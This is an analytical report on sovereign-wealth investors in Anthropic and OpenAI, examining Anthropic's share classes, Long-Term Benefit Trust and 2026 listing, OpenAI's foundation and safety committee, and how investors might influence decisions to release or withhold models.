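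But Amodei was writing in July 2025, when this was much less clear. Anthropic's run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had only just passed $5 billion that August. By May 2026 it was above $47 billion, and investors were competing to get in. A lab also gains from having more bidders, even if it could do without any one of them, because each makes the others pay a little more.

### The critics' case

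In May 2026, Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that democracies must lead in AI. It said the Chinese government already uses the technology to censor speech, repress dissidents, hack other governments and track ethnic minorities. In June, The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) criticized the paper for not mentioning that Abu Dhabi owns part of Anthropic. The Emirates allow no political parties and no free press, and the US State Department's 2024 human rights report cites credible reports of disappearances and of Emirati repression of people in other countries.

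The Intercept bases its criticism on the record of MGX's chair, Sheikh Tahnoon, who also chairs G42 and heads Emirati intelligence. In 2020, Bill Marczak, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, placed him at the centre of a series of hacking and surveillance operations. One involved ToTok, a messaging app that the *New York Times* had reported in 2019 was a covert Emirati surveillance tool. An engineer who had worked at G42 told WIRED that AI analysed all of the app's voice, video and text chats for content the government considered suspicious. If these accounts are right, the chair of one of Anthropic's larger state shareholders helped build the kind of system that Anthropic says democracies must stay ahead in AI to prevent.

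Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that Anthropic's arguments against authoritarianism seem "more based on a cynical policy position than a sincere passion for democracy". He thinks an AI company that persuades the public its profits are a matter of national security can expect lighter regulation.

Anthropic declined to comment, and MGX did not respond. The closest thing to a reply is the 2025 memo, in which Amodei had already dismissed the charge of hypocrisy as a "Comms Headache" and blamed "very stupid" commentators who did not understand the substance. That is a poor answer to Marczak's findings. But the memo is some evidence against Tokson's reading, because Amodei was writing to staff, not to regulators, and he treated enriching dictators as a real downside of the decision.

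The Intercept presents much stronger evidence of hypocrisy than of influence. It gives no example of MGX asking Anthropic for anything, and suggests that MGX's stake is probably small and its influence limited because it bought in late. That understates MGX's position if it made most of its gain on earlier shares, although the holding would still carry few votes. The article also reports that, according to internet address records, both G42 and MGX have set up their systems for staff to use Claude. This makes them customers as well as investors, but the records don't show how much they use it or whether they get anything an ordinary business customer would not.

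The article does not mention Qatar or Singapore, although Qatar put new money into Anthropic months before MGX's first announced round and Singapore's GIC led a round. Critics have focused on Abu Dhabi because of Sheikh Tahnoon, which is reasonable if the worry is surveillance. GIC may be the better case for studying the soft power that Amodei described, since it came back for every round and took a leading part in the last two.

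### What the listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The underwriters then exercised their option to buy 147 million more shares, which raised the proceeds from about $81 billion to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this, and existing shareholders who sold received the rest (Anthropic, 2026). GIC, one of Anthropic's largest investors, decided to stay invested after the IPO (CNA, 2026).

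The listing probably weakened the channel that had worried Amodei most. Anthropic raised nearly $118 billion in a few days, before fees and including the suppliers' non-voting shares. Even without the cash it already held, that is well above the roughly $71 billion of commitments due by the end of September 2027. Anthropic can therefore do without MGX's goodwill, at least for a year or two. If it needs money after that, it can sell shares to the public, where no single fund's absence would matter much. But its commitments in later years run to hundreds of billions of dollars, so it may come to need investors like MGX again.

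Listing also puts pressure on safety decisions. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* imagines OpenAI releasing a more powerful chatbot while Anthropic holds back. Stock analysts might then call Anthropic slow and too safe, and the company would face angry investors on its next earnings call. Those investors would mostly be ordinary fund managers. The co-founders and the trust hold enough votes to ignore them, but a falling share price also makes it more expensive to raise capital and pay staff.

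### Before and after September 2025

If sovereign money had softened Anthropic's positions, the change might be visible in what the company says and promises. Three of those positions can be compared before and after September 2025, when Qatar first put new money into the company.

Anthropic's language about authoritarian states hardly changed. In a 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that "democracies need to be able to set the terms" on which powerful AI arrives. In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic wrote, "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment". It published the paper after MGX co-led one of its funding rounds and in the same month that MGX joined another. But a Gulf shareholder would have had little reason to object, because the paper focuses on China and calls for "the US and its allies" to stay ahead, and Abu Dhabi considers itself one of those allies.

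Anthropic also kept its public position on chip exports. Amodei argued for tighter American controls on sales to China in a January 2025 essay, and in June 2026 Tokson still described restricting such exports as something Anthropic calls for. This is weak evidence of independence for the same reason. Gulf states want chips for themselves, so Anthropic's stance on exports to the Gulf and on data centres there would be better evidence. The Intercept describes the May paper as an embrace of "data center nationalism", a position that a state hoping to host American data centres would be unlikely to want.

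The safety policy did change, in the direction an impatient investor would like. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026, the month of the $30 billion round, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if its rivals did not. By Mowshowitz's reading, the October filing kept that position.

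Competition explains this change at least as well as the shareholders do, and it is the reason Anthropic gave: if one careful lab stops and the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. This reasoning closely resembles the memo's argument about a rule for everyone, which Amodei wrote before any Gulf fund had put new money into the company. By then Anthropic had already decided not to follow a restriction that its rivals ignored. The same belief led it to take Gulf money in 2025 and to drop the unilateral pause in 2026, so the two decisions would have come close together even if no investor had ever mentioned safety.

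MGX's stakes in OpenAI and xAI make the investor explanation weaker still. When Anthropic delays a model and customers switch to one of them, MGX recovers some of the loss. On purely financial grounds, it should mind a delay less than an investor who owns only Anthropic. QIA is in a similar position because it also has a stake in xAI.

The American government's actions are another possible explanation, and the timing makes their effect impossible to isolate. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in late February 2026, the same month as the funding round and the policy revision. In June the company took its two newest models offline after the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them, as Fortune (2026) reported. This is the clearest case of an outsider getting an Anthropic model withdrawn, and the Commerce Department owned no shares in the company.

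Some kinds of influence would not show up in any of these comparisons. Anthropic may have agreed to brief its state shareholders while it was private, and an executive may have dropped an idea before anyone wrote it down because a funding round was about to close. The comparison also has no control group. An otherwise similar lab without sovereign money would show how much of the change came from competition alone, but OpenAI and xAI have taken Gulf money too.

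A better test would be a decision on which the Gulf funds and Anthropic's other shareholders want different things. Data centres in the Gulf come closest, because in 2025 Amodei objected to training Anthropic's largest models there. If Anthropic dropped that objection while still demanding strict controls on China, the influence of its shareholders in Abu Dhabi and Doha would be an obvious possible explanation. Even then, Anthropic could answer that its rivals were already building there.

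## Anthropic's trust and share classes: what they keep from investors

If MGX or GIC objected to one of Anthropic's safety decisions, it could do very little at a shareholder meeting. Anthropic has five classes of stock. The powers that matter most in a dispute, choosing most of the directors and deciding general shareholder votes, belong to two single shares that no investor can buy. Anthropic described the classes in its October registration statement and kept the same terms in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began.

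| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, funds, the co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes for the whole class | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
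| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

The trust fills four of the seven board seats and the founders' share decides the other three, so together they elect the whole board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the two powers together as though they were percentages of one vote. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

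The founders' majority is new. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes, and that the new share class would help insulate them from outside shareholders. State investors who had bought in privately had less say after the listing than before it.

### What a stake is worth in votes

Class A as a whole has 49.9 percent of the general vote, so a sovereign fund that owns 3 percent of Class A has about 1.5 percent of that vote, and a fund that owns 10 percent has about 5 percent. Neither fund can vote on the trust's directors, and the founders can outvote all the other shareholders combined.

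An investor that holds only Class A stock has a larger percentage of that class than of the company, because so much of Anthropic's stock is Class N. Amazon and Google together hold 28 percent of the company in non-voting stock. Anthropic put another 5 percent into its Public Benefit Fund, a pool for donations and other mission spending. That leaves at most about two-thirds of the company in Class A. If all its shares are Class A, a fund with 1 percent of the company, roughly GIC's position, would have about 1.5 percent of Class A and 0.75 percent of the general vote.

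The co-founders have more than 50.1 percent of the vote in practice. By Lichtenberg's figures, each owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together the seven own around 1.7 billion, or some 14 percent of the class, which would add about seven points if they voted together. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under irrevocable proxies, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

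A state fund could in principle gain votes by buying Class N shares from a supplier that has no votes, because those shares generally convert to Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. A fund that bought Amazon's entire stake would pay more than $200 billion at the offer price and hold about 18 percent of the enlarged Class A and 9 percent of the general vote. The founders' percentage of the vote also stays the same when Anthropic issues more stock, whereas at most companies it shrinks.

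A fund's votes would count for more in two cases. The first is that most of the co-founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, in which case its votes follow the split among Class A holders. The second is that the share disappears, which happens once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. The table assumes that every shareholder votes.

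| Share of Class A | General votes while the founders agree | General votes if the founders deadlock | General votes after Class F ends | Votes on the trust's directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 1% | 1% | None |
| 3% | 1.5% | 3% | 3% | None |
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 10% | None |

The seven founders each own billions of dollars of stock, and they could plausibly deadlock over safety. Shareholders don't normally decide whether to release a model, so a split would matter mainly for a merger, a shareholder proposal or a board election. Even in those votes, the founders' Class A shares would outweigh those of any fund now on the list of investors.

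The end of Class F would be a bigger change, because Class A holders would then elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Anthropic has prepared for this with a staggered board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes how the board would then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. Companies once used staggered boards to slow hostile takeovers. A coalition of investors could have to wait up to three years to win all three seats, and it would still have a minority of the board.

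### How the trust works

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees, who hold no equity in Anthropic. Four seats were filled in October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The others are Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

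Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so neither investors nor founders vote on them. Anthropic (2026) announced that the trust had appointed Bernanke. The founders helped choose the first trustees, though. Kevin Frazier, an AI law specialist at the University of Texas, said in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the founders' involvement could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

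Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is legally a "purpose trust", according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Trustees normally manage a trust for named beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees neglect their duty. These trustees instead serve a purpose, benefiting humanity, so no named beneficiary can sue them. The original agreement therefore let the company enforce the trust, along with groups of stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough, according to a passage quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. A state fund that held its shares long enough might qualify as part of such a group. This power is limited, and a fund could use it whether it thought Anthropic too reckless or too cautious.

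The trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Executives decide whether to release a dangerous model, the board can overrule or replace the executives, and the trust can replace most of the board. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in German, described the trust as able to block important company decisions, which probably means that it blocks them through its directors. Frazier had seen no explicit rule that management must defer to the board on whether to release a risky model. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, has written authority to halt a release.

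The trust also gets advance notice of certain actions by the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, gives two examples from the certificate of incorporation in force before the listing: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. If Anthropic agreed to give a Gulf partner a copy of its best model, the trustees would probably hear of it in time to act. They would get no such notice if a fund bought a 3 percent stake, or if Anthropic then briefed that fund privately. Notice also doesn't give the trustees a veto, so they would still have to work through their directors.

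The trust has little experience using its full powers. In 2023 it could elect one of five directors, and its share of the board was to grow with time and with the amount of money Anthropic raised. Anthropic did not announce that trust-appointed directors made up a majority until April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, joined the board. QIA, GIC and MGX had all invested by then.

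The trust's board majority lasted about a month. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the certificate then in force let the chief executive break ties. If the board had split evenly that summer over whether to withhold a model, Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote. The trustees can restore the majority by filling the seat, but this safeguard depends on five part-time trustees paying attention to it.

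### Overruling the trust

Anthropic never put the trust fully outside its shareholders' control. The original design let a supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rose as the trust gained board seats. The designers called this power "a kind of failsafe" for stockholders. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* cites it as a reason to doubt that the trust could ever defy investors.

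Before the listing, abolishing the trust reportedly required 85 percent of the votes, so holders of a little over 15 percent could block it. Four state funds with 3 percent each could not have abolished the trust or blocked its abolition, even together. But anyone who wanted to abolish it would have needed nearly all the large holders, which gave each of them bargaining power.

According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders and employees have together been able to overrule the trust since the listing. If so, investors such as MGX can no longer bargain by threatening to help remove the trustees, and the founders don't have to offer them anything for their support. Employees vote through Class E, and Rijo found a rule under which anyone who leaves for a competitor loses the stock, so a rival cannot gain votes by hiring Anthropic's staff.

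The new rule clearly protects the trust from outside investors better than the old one did, but it may be weaker against the founders, who no longer need the agreement of people outside the company. The founders still need the employees' agreement, so they cannot remove the trust by themselves. Stokel-Walker thinks any change to the structure would be very difficult because several parties have to agree.

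Anthropic's employees are hard to predict. Many joined because of the company's stated concern about safety, but much of their wealth is in its stock, so a long delay to a model would make them poorer. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, a staff revolt helped bring him back within days. An alliance of popular founders and well-paid staff against a few outside trustees is probably a more realistic threat to the trust than anything a sovereign fund could organise.

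Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share passing to another holder. KSL reports that even if that holder had no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. This offers some protection, but those provisions call for a balance of interests, and a director who wanted to release a risky model could usually cite benefits to weigh against the risk.

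### The warning from Ben & Jerry's

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, thinks people judge such arrangements too much by who is in charge at the time. His example, which he has worked on with Reiter, is the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer-goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would look after the company's social mission.

The agreement was easy to keep while the two sides got along. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories. Several American states, including Arizona and New Jersey, responded by selling Unilever securities held in public funds. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to its local licensee over the independent board's objection, and the ice cream stayed on sale. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned in 2025, saying the promised independence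 was gone.

The American states acted much as people worry sovereign investors might. They had no vote on the independent board and didn't need one, because they could press the parent company that controlled the money. It is uncertain how much they influenced Unilever, which also faced complaints from the Israeli government and a lawsuit from the licensee.

Fried told Fortune (2026) that a governance arrangement has to work for decades, so its designers must "imagine successors who are not as congenial" as the people in place now. He was talking mainly about OpenAI, whose directors he considers no more constrained than they were in 2023, though he conceded that they would probably do nothing extreme in the near term. The same argument would apply to Anthropic's trustees. Each group picks the next, so a few poor choices could weaken the trust for a long time, and no outsider can correct them.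 Frazier similarly calls the selection of five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

There are good reasons to think Anthropic's trust is better protected than Ben & Jerry's independent board was. Unilever owned all of Ben & Jerry's, and the board belonged to a subsidiary. Anthropic has no parent company, and its trust elects most of the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. A buyer could not sell off part of Anthropic, as Unilever did with Ben & Jerry's Israeli business, over the objections of a united majority of the trust's directors. The rules that apply once the founders leave also suggest that Anthropic took the problem of successors seriously.

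These replies work well against a shareholder who wants to act as Unilever did. They work less well if the founders and employees act that way, since they have the power to change the trust. Fried's warning therefore applies more to the people who run Anthropic than to Abu Dhabi.

### What investors held before the listing, and what ended

Anthropic's private investors held preferred stock, which usually gives its owners priority over ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or fails. Holders of the voting preferred stock elected one of the seven directors, Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital. In early October, loops found that her approval still mattered for certain issues of new shares, such as employee option plans. If she refused, provisions protecting the preferred holders from dilution took effect.

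Earlier versions of the certificate gave Razavi more power. For matters listed in a private agreement, Anthropic needed the approval of either 61 percent of its directors or the director elected by the preferred shareholders. The trust's four directors make up only 57 percent of a seven-member board, so they would have needed Razavi or another director to approve anything on the list. Nothing suggests that the list covered model releases, but the rule meant investors could hold up a decision that all four trust directors supported. Anthropic removed it from the certificate before the listing.

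The preferred shareholders' right to elect a director has ended too. None of the five classes is preferred stock, and the trust and the founders now choose everyone on the board. Razavi, or any other investor's representative, can keep a seat only if the founders vote for them. The protection against dilution has presumably ended as well, since it belonged to the preferred stock.

It is less clear what happened to the investors' rights agreement, which was private until Anthropic filed it with the October registration statement. Agreements of this type typically contain information rights, which usually lapse at a listing, and registration rights, which oblige the company to help large holders sell their shares to the public. Registration rights usually survive the listing but pose little danger to safety decisions. Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements at the same time, so the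 documents that loops had asked it on October 7 to publish came out, at least in part, less than three weeks later.

A private investor can also negotiate a side letter, a separate contract giving it something other investors do not get. American rules require a listed company to publish contracts that are material to the business as a whole, but a side letter promising technical briefings to a holder of about 1 percent might well fall below that standard. No side letter with any of Anthropic's state investors is public. Such a promise would now also have to comply with the rules against selective disclosure, though a fund would still have any information it received before November.

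### Pressure that needs no votes

Anthropic's filing gives figures for some of the leverage its suppliers have through their contracts. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, which are redacted in the published contracts. If Anthropic withheld a model and missed a target, some of that money could arrive late or not at all, regardless of who elected the directors. Broadcom's $42 billion of notes, which cover Anthropic's chip rent, normally carry 9 percent interest, but notes issued during what the contract calls a Breach Period carry 13 percent.

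No state fund is known to have terms like these. But a fund could ask for them if Anthropic needed private money again, and the share classes would not prevent the board from agreeing. Refusing might be the most useful thing the trust's directors could do about sovereign investors, but they would have to do it when the company was short of cash.

Delaware law also lets shareholders with at least $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation sue over whether its directors balanced profit, the public purpose and the interests of affected people. That is about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price, which any of the state funds could easily afford. Such a suit would be hard to win, because the law protects directors who make an informed, disinterested decision that a reasonable person could approve. A director who withheld a model after careful testing would have a strong defence.

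The structure also does not restrain a government that acts through licences or orders, as the Commerce Department did in June. The trustees are independent in the sense that they have no financial stake in Anthropic, but they can still have ties to a state. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government on national security. Chris Liddell, who appears to be one of the trust's directors and sits on the board's safety and risk committee, worked in the Trump White House. People with these ties may be better at judging when an official's request is reasonable, but they may also find it harder to refuse one.

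## OpenAI and Abu Dhabi: a large funder facing a foundation-controlled company

In November 2026, while Anthropic was selling shares to the public, OpenAI had put off its own listing and was trying to fill a private round in which Emirati funds were likely to be the largest backers. OpenAI has strong formal protections against investor influence because a nonprofit foundation appoints its directors and a safety committee can stop the release of a model. But in November 2023 its nonprofit board also had full legal control, and investors without a board seat still helped reverse the board's dismissal of the chief executive, Sam Altman, within five days.

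### From one backer among many to the anchor

MGX first invested in OpenAI in October 2024. Fortune (2024) listed it among the backers of a $6.6 billion round, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, that valued OpenAI at $157 billion. SoftBank dominated the next round, $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation, and supplied $7.5 billion of the first $10 billion, according to Fortune (2025). In October 2025 MGX was one of the buyers when OpenAI's employees sold $6.6 billion of their own shares at a $500 billion valuation, a sale that brought the company no cash.

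MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round of 2026 but supplied only a small part of the money. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced the first $110 billion in February, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. MGX joined a month later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) named it as one of five firms leading a last portion of about $10 billion. Even if MGX had supplied all $12 billion that did not come from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, it would have bought only 1.4 percent of OpenAI. CFOtech UK's *OpenAI raises USD $122 billion in record AI funding* (2026) lists Microsoft and many funds as investors in the same portion. Circlo, a weaker source, also lists Singapore's Temasek, so Abu Dhabi is probably not the only state with shares in OpenAI.

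In the autumn round, by contrast, OpenAI asked for $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion and presented the price as fixed. Investors normally propose terms and a lead investor negotiates the price, but Stanciuc reports that OpenAI had no lead at that stage. MGX was discussing a syndicate of Emirati funds that might supply up to $10 billion. OpenAI also wanted commitments before Anthropic's listing, partly because the two companies were courting some of the same investors, according to *Reuters* (2026), EconoTimes' summary of the news agency's reporting.

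Some investors objected to the valuation, and OpenAI cut it by $150 billion. By October 22, Emirati investors and Coatue were leading the round at $1.25 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). Technology shares were falling at the time because of worries about AI spending (Milwaukee Sun, *OpenAI seeks $20 billion after cutting funding target, FT says*). Some investors then reduced their commitments, and the fundraising target fell to about $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*).

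The round has closed only in part. Investors wired $11 billion on November 6, as Deutscher reports. A week later, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reported $15 billion, citing CNBC. But Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026) reports that the Financial Times still put the total at about $11 billion on December 1 and said OpenAI had given investors more time to commit. CNBC may have counted promises as well as cash. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Has $11 Billion Secured* (2026) had suggested that wealthy individuals might fill the gap, but one financial adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy client was interested, and described "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors.

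The Emiratis were very probably the largest investors, but neither OpenAI nor the funds have confirmed it. TMTPost reported on the day of the first close that they were expected to be, and Deutscher's account of the wire transfers names no backers. The only published term is the price. Nobody outside the deal knows whether the Emirati group obtained a board observer, consent rights or technical briefings. One person told CNBC that, alongside the money, OpenAI was negotiating for more computing capacity in the Emirates, in addition to its Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi.

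OpenAI needed the money partly because it had decided to stay private for longer. Deutscher puts its chip and data-centre commitments at more than $665 billion, against net revenue of about $50 billion a year. A listing would have given it access to much more capital, but Altman said in September that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". According to Stanciuc, OpenAI attributed the delay to its focus on AI safety. If that was the real reason, a decision made for safety left the company more dependent on a foreign state's money. OpenAI may also have doubted it would get the price it wanted.

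### A third of the round for 0.7 percent of the company

If the Emirati syndicate had supplied the full $10 billion in the round as OpenAI first planned it, it would have provided a third of the money but received only 0.7 percent of the equity, because the company would have been valued at $1.4 trillion before the round and $1.43 trillion after it. The syndicate would have ranked far down the list of shareholders by votes, but the executive who had to raise the money would have ranked it first.

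An investor's share of a funding round exceeds the stake it buys by a factor equal to the company's value after the round divided by the amount raised. This factor is the same however much the investor puts in. It was about 48 in the original plan but only 7 in the $122 billion round, because OpenAI sold about a seventh of itself. When a very valuable company raises a comparatively small sum, its funders therefore matter much more than their shareholdings suggest.

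The table works this out for four cases. Only Amazon's is a real investment.

| Case | Investment | Round | Company's value afterwards | Stake bought | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emirati syndicate, original plan (hypothetical) | $10bn | $30bn | $1.43tn | 0.7% | 33% |
| Emirati syndicate, first close only (hypothetical) | $5bn | $11bn | $1.26tn | 0.4% | 45% |
| Amazon, early 2026 | $50bn | $122bn | $852bn | 5.9% | 41% |
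| MGX, early 2026 (hypothetical) | $2bn | $122bn | $852bn | 0.2% | 1.6% |

But a large share of a round gives an investor leverage only if the company would struggle to replace the money. OpenAI did not have more offers than it could accept in the autumn, so an investor who withdrew would have been harder to replace. If an anchor investor had withdrawn, smaller investors might also have left, since they often take its commitment as a sign that somebody has examined the company's finances.

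Investors got their way in one documented case during the round, when OpenAI agreed to the lower price they wanted. They did this without using a vote, and the new investors did not yet have one. But the concession was about money, and a lab might accept a lower valuation long before it gave in to investors on a dangerous model.

Even $10 billion is a modest sum relative to OpenAI's spending. Dina notes that the company told investors in February it was aiming to spend about $600 billion in total on computing by 2030, which is $10 billion a month if spread evenly over five years. Losing the Emirati money would have forced OpenAI to borrow, cut or delay something, but it would hardly have put the company out of business.

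### Who can stop a model

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The nonprofit that had controlled the business became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26 percent of the shares. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

The foundation controls OpenAI Group through special rights to appoint and remove all of its directors, not through its 26 percent stake. The new shares sold in the $122 billion round alone would have cut a 26 percent holding to about 22 percent, but the foundation could still replace the whole board. MGX could not change that by buying ordinary shares.

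Altman, or someone he names, ordinarily decides whether to release a model. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for dangerous capabilities, revised in April 2025, an internal staff group reviews the tests and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. The executives can be overruled by OpenAI Group's directors or by the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the foundation rather than the company. The committee's chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

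Much of this rests on promises that OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both had been examining the restructuring, because state attorneys general police the use of charitable assets. Delaware's Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection that listed the conditions on which she relied. California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. Three of the commitments bear directly on a safety decision:

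- The committee can require OpenAI to add safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- On questions of safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, where he attends meetings as an observer and receives the directors' papers.

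The second rule is unusually strong. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation must balance investors' interests against other interests, so they can give investors' losses some weight. An OpenAI director would break the rule by voting to release a withheld model because MGX was threatening to leave the funding round. But a careful director could justify the same vote as serving the mission. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and its leaders believe that it must build the technology to do so. On that view, running out of money would harm the mission.

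A promise is worth little if nobody can enforce it, and the people who can do so here are few.

| Safeguard | Who can enforce it | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation appoints and removes directors | The foundation, through the courts if the company resisted | Most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the restructuring |
| Safety committee can halt a release | The foundation's board; the attorneys general if the foundation let the power lapse | The foundation's board chooses the committee |
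| Directors consider only the mission on safety | The foundation, by replacing them; the attorneys general; possibly large shareholders | Someone has to decide what counts as a safety question |
| Memorandum with California | California's attorney general, who is a party to it | The office has to learn of a breach and go to court |
| Conditions in Delaware's statement | Delaware's attorney general | The statement is not a contract, so the office would rely on its general powers over charities |

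OpenAI's shareholders have the same right to sue under Delaware law as Anthropic's, but that right is harder to use at a private company, where it takes at least 2 percent of the shares. At the November price, 2 percent of OpenAI is worth about $25 billion. Microsoft holds well over 2 percent, as does SoftBank, whose stake EconoTimes puts at about 13 percent after $64.6 billion of investment, but neither is likely to sue for more caution. OpenAI's employees and users, and members of the public, cannot use this right to enforce the foundation's duties.

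That leaves the two attorneys general as the only outsiders with both the power and a reason to act. They had the most leverage before the restructuring, when OpenAI needed their consent. Now they have to notice a problem in a technical field and persuade a court. Voters in both states chose an attorney general in November 2026, so the promises will have to hold after the officials who obtained them leave office.

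The overlap between the two boards is a more immediate weakness. When the restructuring took effect, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board, including Altman. OpenAI promised Delaware that at least two foundation directors would be independent of the company's board within a year. That would be an improvement, but two directors would still be a minority of the foundation's board, which is supposed to oversee the company.

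### How investors helped to reverse a board in 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of the OpenAI nonprofit dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They had the legal right to do so. Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion, had no seat on the board and learned of the dismissal minutes before the public did. OpenAI had warned investors in their agreements that the company's duty was to its mission and that they might never see a return.

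Investors could not overrule the directors, so they and others used the directors' need for a functioning company as leverage. Early on Monday Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Greg Brockman to run a new AI laboratory. Brockman, OpenAI's president, had resigned in protest. Microsoft was also ready to hire their colleagues, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow the two men unless the directors restored Altman and resigned. Microsoft's offer strengthened the threat because the employees would not have to look for new jobs. They could also have continued much of their work there, since Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's technology and ran the data centres it depended on.

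The employees also had a financial reason to sign. Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy shares from them at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Many stood to lose life-changing sums. Thrive and other investors pressed for Altman's return, and some looked into suing the directors. According to press reports, OpenAI had also received only a fraction of Microsoft's investment, and much of the total was to come as computing time. Microsoft could presumably have made that computing time harder to get.

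By Tuesday night the directors had agreed to take Altman back. Of the four who had voted against him, only Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora, stayed on the board. In return, Altman accepted an outside investigation and did not regain his board seat until the following March. Microsoft obtained an observer's seat, which it gave up in 2024.

It is hard to say how much investors contributed to this. The staff were loyal to Altman and might have revolted without Microsoft's offer, and the directors hurt their own case by explaining almost nothing. But the offer gave the employees a way out, and Thrive's purchase gave them something to lose if they stayed.

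It is also unclear whether the board dismissed Altman over safety. WilmerHale, the law firm OpenAI hired to investigate, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety. But Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The case is a better test of whether a mission-driven board can withstand pressure from investors and staff than of how OpenAI handles a dangerous model.

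### Would today's structure hold?

Jesse Fried's view that OpenAI's directors are no more constrained than they were in 2023 seems right about the pressure on them but too harsh about the law. In 2023 the only tool the directors used was firing the chief executive, Sam Altman, which split the company at once. The safety committee can now take a much smaller step, such as telling OpenAI to hold back one model for two months while engineers fix a safeguard, without removing Altman. Employees who would resign over the loss of their leader would be much less likely to resign over a delay. Any director who wanted to give way to an investor would also have to explain the decision to two attorneys general.

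OpenAI's employees can leave as easily as ever. Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, and Anthropic, Google and Meta would all hire its researchers. The staff are also much richer on paper than they were when the company was worth $86 billion, and a public listing is close. A decision by the committee to block an important model in the months before the listing would affect the wealth of every employee with shares.

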